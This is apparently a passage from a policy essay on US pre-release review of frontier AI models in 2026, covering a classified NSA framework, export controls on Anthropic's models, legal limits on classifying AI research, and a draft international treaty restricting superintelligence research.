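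*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) refers to an NSA-led group that develops the framework. The order itself assigns the work jointly to the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security, but does not create a standing group. It gives the NSA's director the final decision on each model. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although it requires the three departments to consult the director of NIST.

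The NSA is a natural choice to judge hacking tools because it uses them. But the order covers only cyber capabilities, while CAISI had also been studying biological weapons.

### CAISI stops publishing

The week after Trump signed the order, the *Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. Its unnamed sources said one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They also said the White House had told CAISI in May to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer confirmed that the page disappeared without explanation.

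The *Journal* quoted a White House spokeswoman who praised Cairncross and said the whole administration was working closely together. The reports almost certainly stopped, since AP found the same in November and members of Congress began asking about it in August. The reason is much less certain. Some of the *Journal*'s sources described a struggle over which agency would control testing. If they were right, officials may have silenced CAISI partly to settle that struggle, and the danger of its reports may have mattered less.

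The instruction was also broader than its stated purpose. Officials reportedly stopped all the reports, including assessments of how well models answer questions about viruses, which have little to do with classified tests of hacking. They finished the framework in August but did not let the reports resume.

CAISI could still test models and brief other agencies. OpenAI wanted it to have more resources, which is some evidence that companies didn't see its work as a threat to their secrets.

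### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the administration sent Anthropic an export-control letter covering two of its models, including its newest, Fable. Anthropic shut off access to both models, and the administration withdrew the letter on 30 June.

Export controls can also cover foreigners inside the United States, and a company with a huge number of online customers can't easily tell which of them are foreign. This may be why a letter about exports led to Americans losing access to the models too. De Mooy writes that Anthropic's customers had no warning and no published criteria for working out when the models might return.

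The argument for the letter is that if Fable could find serious flaws in widely used software, even 19 days would give programmers time to repair some of them. But the administration didn't publish the evidence that would let outsiders judge whether the letter achieved anything, or publicly explain what had become safe by 30 June.

Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of American companies, apparently at the government's request. According to De Mooy, the restriction lasted two weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order had already become an involuntary approval system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

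The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing, and an executive order can't create a licensing system without a law that allows it. The letter to Anthropic relied on export law. But a company deciding whether to volunteer its next model would probably consider both the order and the letter. If it refused the review, officials could use export law against the finished product, and the company would lose customers while it contested the decision. Nobody outside the companies can say how much this influenced OpenAI, which could also have had its own reasons for caution.

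### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, and an official confirmed this to reporters without describing the framework's contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. The White House did not publish the framework, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

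Outsiders know the scope of the Trump administration's pre-release review of AI models only from leaks. AFP's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) cites an Axios report that the review covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of them. People familiar with the plan told Politico that the review would cover only American developers' leading products and exempt cheaper ones.

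If these accounts are right, the review leaves out models that people can download, which no developer could switch off the way Anthropic switched off Fable. Officials could reply that the best closed models are usually ahead of open ones, so testing them shows what everyone will soon have. That supports starting with closed models, but it is a weak argument for ignoring an open model that catches up.

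In September the rules were still secret. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or even say that one had taken place, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains. The public learned from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had submitted its Astra model for review. He called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to publish the framework, as did a coalition of groups from the left and right.

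Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that most developers of open-source models didn't see the draft. A large company that has read the rules can prepare for a review, while a smaller one has to guess whether it will face one.

### Changes in the autumn

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the heads of six technology companies. They promised internal controls, a team to check the controls, an independent committee to oversee that team, and outside auditors. The same day he ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

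In October 2026 Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026) describes it as a body for coordinating federal policy, with a report on risks and opportunities due within 120 days, by early February 2027. Trump also asked his existing council of science and technology advisers to report on risks.

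The companies' oversight committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 and will judge whether they are keeping to the accord, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (iDNES.cz, December 2026). The companies also promised to have their internal teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told AP anonymously that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political appointees might soften or bury unwelcome findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the unit more influence and money.

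Conner wrote on 13 October that the administration still hadn't released the framework (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). CAISSI's assessments hadn't returned as of an AP report on 8 November. On 24 November, however, the centre asked for public comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives scientists until 22 February to respond. They can criticise a general method of testing, but they can't see the tests used to decide whether a model is covered.

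### Who advises, and what a laboratory learns

Under the order, the NSA's director consults other officials. No outside scientists are guaranteed a seat, and no committee comparable to the biosecurity board reviews the criteria. Officials hear from companies, which know the technology best, but the companies that commented on the draft framework make the products it covers. Michael Osterholm complained of a similar conflict of interest at the H5N1 meeting in 2012.

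The Super Intelligence Force doesn't obviously solve this. Its leader runs the intelligence agencies, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer has a role too. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that such appointments frame model safety as a national security matter, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The science council's report could add other views, but the council advises on policy and has no stated role in reviewing models.

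A laboratory may learn very little about the assessment of its own model. The order directs officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the officials decide what to share. If they tell a company only that its model is covered, its engineers won't know which ability to restrict. If they explain everything, they reveal which abilities they test for. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same difficulty with Hans Bethe's article in 1950.

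A company can learn something about the threshold even from a yes-or-no answer. Suppose it can place its models on a 16-level scale of hacking ability, and the threshold could be at any level. Each answer can halve the possibilities, so four well-chosen submissions would be enough to find it. In practice this would take longer, because companies submit few models and measure ability imprecisely. But large developers that go through the review repeatedly would get a clearer idea of the threshold over time, while newcomers and outside scientists would still know nothing about it.

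De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that security review is reasonable and that some of it should be classified. She proposes five questions that anyone affected should be able to answer.

| De Mooy's question | What the order provides | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Those above a classified threshold | Public categories of capability and a stated standard of evidence |
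| How long can review last? | Up to 30 days before release to partners | A firm limit, after which the company may release the model by default |
| Who gets early access? | Partners that the company and the government choose | Published criteria |
| How can a developer object? | No procedure | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn? | No duty to publish anything | Yearly statistics and prompt notice of any restriction |

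The fourth matters most for the quality of the decisions. Even the NSA's voluntary scheme for cryptography papers offered authors reasons and a review. Developers of AI models have no equivalent, although a mistaken decision could harm them far more than a delayed paper harms its author.

### Publishing thresholds while keeping methods secret

The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A test that asks a model to break into realistic systems may contain unrepaired flaws, and the results show which attacks the government expects. An opinion columnist in Semafor adds that early access gives the government a head start in both offensive and defensive hacking, which it would want to keep private anyway. The columnist also doubts that officials have much to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

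Keeping test questions secret also makes the results more reliable. If the questions are online, models may learn the answers in training and score well without having the underlying ability. Scale AI, which works with CAISSI, kept the questions in its DualChem chemistry test private for this reason. It still described the test and published findings, from which outsiders can learn a good deal without learning how to make anything. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried the 600-question test on about 30 models and that the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use.

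De Mooy wants the government to keep only part of its AI review process secret, as it did with encryption exports. Those export rules gave key lengths publicly, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. For AI, the government could publish a simple screen so that developers know when to expect a review, and keep the detailed tests secret.

The comparison with encryption is imperfect because a company chooses the length of a key and knows it before selling the product, but doesn't choose how good a model will be at hacking and may find out only by testing it. The obvious number to publish is the amount of computing used in training, which developers know in advance. An earlier federal rule used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. But if better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations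 today could have an equal in two years that takes 5 × 10²⁵, which would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold. Further training can also add dangerous abilities with little extra computing. De Mooy therefore treats computing only as a first screen, to use alongside tests of what the model can do.

Officials could object that any public threshold would encourage developers to stop just short of it and show a hostile government which models the United States considers dangerous. Stopping just short is a real problem if the threshold is based on computing power. It is a smaller problem for a description such as "finds and exploits unknown flaws in widely used software without human help", because a developer who doesn't know the test questions can't easily tune a model to narrowly fail them. A foreign intelligence agency would also learn very little from such a description, because AI companies publish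 similar ones in their safety policies.

Secrecy about outcomes is the hardest part to defend. Before release, a finding that a model is very good at hacking might encourage someone to steal it. After release, a foreign agency can run its own tests, though the public version may have safeguards that the government's testers could switch off. By then, an attacker would gain little from knowing that officials reviewed the model, how long they took or whether they asked for changes.

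## Law and treaty proposals to restrict AI publications, 2025–2026

The export controls and reviews of 2026 applied to finished AI models but not to papers that explain how to build better ones. Congress had also never written a law for a model that works out a secret by itself. Lawyers and AI researchers have made proposals about both problems, which need different rules because a model that describes a working hydrogen bomb spreads knowledge that the law already restricts, while a paper on a better way to train models isn't secret until a government decides to make it so.

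### Nuclear secrets in a model's answers

If someone asks a model how a hydrogen bomb works, it might combine public facts from textbooks, old government reports and magazine articles into a correct design. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapon information regardless of who produces it, and in the *Progressive* case the government persuaded a judge that public facts can become dangerous when a writer puts them together. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, think the same reasoning could apply to the model's answer.

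The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States. A court can also stop anyone who is about to break the Act. Officials could start by subpoenaing the developer so they can examine its model's output.

Secrecy law may apply differently to closed and open models. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights, the numbers it learned in training, on its own computers and can filter the answers, so perhaps only an answer that gets past the filter is secret. Anyone can download an open model's weights and remove the safeguards. Zhang and Henderson suggest that if users can retrieve nuclear secrets from an open model, the weights themselves may be born secret, from the moment training put the information there. Posting the weights could then be illegal, and nobody could recall the copies.

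The Act would therefore be most useful before an open model is released. An order to take the model down after release would confirm that it contained a real secret, as the lawsuit against *The Progressive* confirmed that the magazine's article did.

Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a developer would be liable for such an answer. Once the judge in the *Progressive* case decided that the article was dangerous, he assumed that the publishers had reason to expect harm. AI companies have also given prosecutors some evidence by warning about their own products. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that models were substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. If such warnings count against a company, it has a reason to publish fewer of them.

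The prediction of liability is probably too strong. It relies heavily on one district judge's preliminary ruling, and the energy secretary or deputy secretary would first have to agree to treat the answer as Restricted Data.

A developer would have trouble checking its model. Staff without clearances often can't tell a correct design from a plausible wrong one, and if the model produces a correct one during a test, the company may have created Restricted Data. Zhang and Henderson want the government to set clear thresholds and a testing process that small developers can also use. They would include AI systems that do research on their own, since these might reconstruct a secret that was never in their training data.

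Federal law may leave states little room to act. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made developers liable if their models helped someone cause mass casualties with nuclear or other weapons. The governor vetoed it, but even if he had signed it, the federal Act might have overridden the nuclear part.

Zhang and Henderson also doubt that restricting information is the right approach. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources, and the government classified his work. If ordinary people can get a model to design a bomb, governments might do better to concentrate on later steps, most obviously obtaining uranium or plutonium.

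### What American law allows

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover most research that makes AI more capable. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that no existing law authorises officials to classify such research. Their list of legal obstacles is more convincing because they favour restriction and work for organisations concerned about catastrophic risks from AI.

Officials can classify AI research that the government owns or controls, but companies do most of the leading work. The Biden administration based some AI rules on the Defense Production Act of 1950. That law is meant to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher consider it a poor basis for keeping research from the public. Recent Supreme Court decisions make it harder to stretch existing laws in this way. In 2022 the court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a question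 of major economic or political significance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of their own powers. Congress would therefore have to pass a law that plainly covered the classification of AI research.

Officials used export law against Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it would be much less useful against a paper because it mostly exempts published research.

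Congress would also have to respect the First Amendment, which protects some parts of AI research more than others.

| What the government might restrict | Protection, according to Mark and Scher |
|---|---|
| A university researcher's paper | Protected, because courts have long defended academic freedom |
| A company's research paper | Probably protected, though perhaps less strongly |
| Training algorithms | Probably protected, because people write them and discuss them with each other |
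| Model weights | Probably not protected, because they are instructions to a machine |
| Text that a person produces with a model | Probably protected as that person's speech |

The third and fourth rows rely partly on Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, in which an appeals court protected only code that people can read. That court later withdrew its opinion, so neither row describes settled law.

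Classifying a paper doesn't by itself stop a newspaper from printing it. The government lost when it asked the courts to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, which were already classified. To obtain such a prior restraint, officials must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". For the hydrogen bomb, they could point to what the weapon had done in tests. A training method would cause harm only after somebody used it to build a more capable model and then misused the model or lost control of it. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI that a court could treat as comparable evidence.

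Congress could more easily require a licence to release a model. Courts accept some licensing systems that affect speech if officials have clear standards, decide promptly, bear the burden of justifying a refusal and are subject to judicial review. The government may also justify restrictions by citing less certain dangers. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, although the government hadn't shown that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help defend limits on a model that could assist with biological weapons.

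Rulemaking would be slow. A major rule can take up to 90 days of White House review, then 30 to 60 days of public comment, then up to 90 more days of review. That adds up to seven or eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. Their concern about speed is reasonable, but public comment lets outside scientists explain that a rule is too broad, and a faster agency would need another way to hear from them.

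### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft agreement that would go much further than secrecy by stopping some AI research altogether. The four authors, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They don't expect developers to learn how to control such a system before they build one.

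The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These limits would weaken if research continued, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At realistic but optimistic speeds, 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After two more years of research at that pace, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 81 days. Some discoveries come without warning and bring larger reductions at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about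 seven.

The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

1. training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train;
2. methods for training across scattered computers, or for evading the computing limits in some other way;
3. advances in making AI chips;
4. designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Scientists could still use AI to diagnose disease, discover drugs or model the climate, provided they didn't advance general abilities towards superintelligence.

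Research Controls, a division of the coalition's technical body, would classify restricted research as controlled or prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled work while their own government monitored it and made it available to the division. Governments would have to prevent prohibited work and could not support it by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, so a country's rules could cover a professor's lectures as well as her papers.

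Each member country would send a representative to Research Controls. The division would answer researchers' questions about the boundary between permitted and prohibited research, and could move that boundary as the field changed. Scher and colleagues compare this to the way an American agency decides day to day which nuclear information is secret. Some flexibility is unavoidable because nobody can predict next year's discoveries, but a scientist might begin a permitted project and find it prohibited before she finishes. The representatives would answer to governments, and the article on research reserves no places for independent scientists.

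### A hypothetical paper under the draft

A university researcher training a model to read X-rays might find a method that reaches the same accuracy with 40 percent less computing and seems to work on language models too. She would want to publish it.

The draft permits her X-ray model because it serves one medical purpose. It is less likely to permit a paper on the method, since readers could use the method to train general-purpose models. She could try to publish the model without the method, but other hospitals couldn't reproduce her work.

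The saving may not be large enough to count. The draft's text covers methods that "dramatically" reduce computing. At the average rate of progress, the field would gain another 40 percent in five or six months, which doesn't sound dramatic. But the commentary attached to the draft says the prohibition would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. On that reading, even a saving of 5 percent could be prohibited.

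If Research Controls classed a researcher's method as controlled, she would have to let officials examine her results, but she might still be able to publish them. If it classed the method as prohibited, she would have to stop, and she couldn't teach the method to her students. She would report it through a secure channel for accidental discoveries, which each country would have to set up. Such a channel would have been useful to the Australian mousepox researchers in 2001.

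She could ask the division to reconsider where it had drawn the boundary. The draft's formal dispute procedure, however, is only for governments.

### Checking that scientists comply

Each government would want evidence that the others weren't continuing the research in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with scientists and software that searches laboratories' code for prohibited methods.

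One of the measures is prepublication review, in which organisations and researchers likely to do prohibited work would submit their results before publishing them. Reviewers, perhaps with automated help, would check whether the work was allowed. Scher ranks this eighth of 12 measures for organisations already known to the authorities. Review can catch careless authors but not people working in secret, who won't submit their papers. Computer scientists often post their code online while they are still working, so a method could be public before its paper reached a reviewer. Scher notes that researchers in the riskiest areas would have to stop doing this.

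Researchers could also register their plans before starting. This would help keep them from accidentally doing prohibited work, and would make it harder for a violator to claim ignorance. But it is hard to predict what a project will lead to, as the X-ray researcher found.

Small secret projects are a bigger problem. About half the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. The draft treaty doesn't require finding them, since it lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Many of those innovations could therefore have come from equipment the treaty allows.

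Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to find out which were useful. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the leading models, so inspectors could keep track of many of them. This second advantage may not last if AI systems take over the research, because they are easy to copy and a secret project that used them would need computers but few human experts.

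Governments could also use these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, though the risk varies widely. A confidential telephone line for whistleblowers is hard to abuse, while software that monitors scientists' computers would help any government that wanted to find its critics.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The treaty proposal cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, as do Mark and Scher. The Act is a fairly good precedent for restricting a model that reveals a nuclear bomb design, because it covers the same secret, but a weaker one for restricting research on training methods.

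| Question | Nuclear weapon design | A better way to train AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can a reviewer recognise the danger? | Usually, because the topics are fairly narrow | Often not, because harmless and dangerous models can use the same method |
| How soon would others find it? | Anywhere from months to many years | Often within months |
| Do scarce materials slow its use? | Yes, a bomb needs uranium or plutonium | Yes, but better methods reduce the number of chips needed |
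| Do safety researchers need it? | Few outside the weapons programme do | Many do, inside and outside the leading companies |

Even a reviewer with full knowledge of the field would find some AI papers hard to judge, because the benefit of several important methods depends on model size. A paper based on small experiments could make a method look much more or less useful than it is. The *Physical Review* faced a similar difficulty in 1940 with the paper on element 93, but a few physicists already knew why it was dangerous.

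Estimated lead times in AI are short. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A lead based on methods that depend on very large experiments should last longer, because fewer laboratories can afford to look for such methods.

The nuclear comparison works best for materials. Advanced chips come from a few companies, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. A government can monitor those companies much as inspectors monitor uranium. But AI research can cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third every year, and no physics paper ever reduced the uranium needed for a bomb at that rate. Because AI research can gradually remove the need for large numbers of chips, governments that limit chips have a reason to restrict research as well.

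The comparison is weakest for safety research. The treaty proposal suggests keeping the restrictions until scientists have a years-long record of solving alignment problems. Yet its commentary would also prohibit advances in post-training, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a lot of alignment research is about that stage. Scientists could still study existing models, and Research Controls might make exceptions. The draft doesn't specify how to treat a method that makes models both safer and more capable.

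### Would restriction be worth it?

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they support it because they think limits on chips would otherwise fail. As methods improved, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers, eventually including those in people's homes. Scher and colleagues don't want that and doubt it would be possible.

A worldwide ban could also protect a result for longer than secrecy in one country. When American physicists withheld their fission papers, scientists elsewhere kept working. If every major government stopped a line of research, fewer people would be looking for the withheld result. Scher guesses that criminalizing the research would reduce effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. If discoveries slowed in proportion, a method that others would have found in six months would take them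 five to 50 years. He calls his guess speculative, and a small secret team with good AI systems might achieve far more than expected for its size. Still, the argument is a serious reason to doubt that AI secrets can last only a few months.

The case for the agreement depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be. Scher and colleagues think a 10 percent chance of human extinction is enough to justify the agreement. With so much at stake, even a short delay could be worth enormous sacrifices. But this argument has the same weakness as the judge's reasoning in the *Progressive* case if it ignores how much a particular paper adds to the danger.

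An American secrecy law without a treaty would probably be the worst arrangement. Companies could keep using methods they weren't allowed to publish, while universities and smaller firms fell behind. The leading companies would gain power, and other countries would continue their own research. The draft avoids much of this by stopping the companies too. The draft argues that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. But the treaty would also concentrate power, by giving the American and Chinese governments great influence over what scientists everywhere may study.

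Outsiders would also find it harder to notice mistakes, because they can't judge whether a method should be secret if they can't read about it. They already have this problem with the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing models.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, want AI companies to publish more. They were responding to a 2026 open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to pace the development of the most capable models. The group takes the risks of automated AI research seriously, but thinks outsiders need to know how AI is improving so they can prepare. It would like companies to describe their models' design, training and data in detail again, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in 2020. Scientists outside the companies could then do better work on alignment and security.

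Fist and colleagues don't think this would help China much, because the leading companies in both countries probably know most of the general findings already. The same argument counts against secrecy, since withholding a paper gains no lead time over a rival who already knows what is in it. The argument is weaker for smaller groups, who may not know the methods and could learn them from the paper.

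They would leave the publication of scientific findings voluntary, but want Congress to require more openness about risks. They cite the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to explain publicly how they review risks before using a new model inside the company, and to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers would also send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

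Even Fist and colleagues would keep some breakthroughs secret, particularly where foreign companies have nothing comparable. Someone would have to identify those breakthroughs, and the people best able to do so mostly work for the companies that own them.
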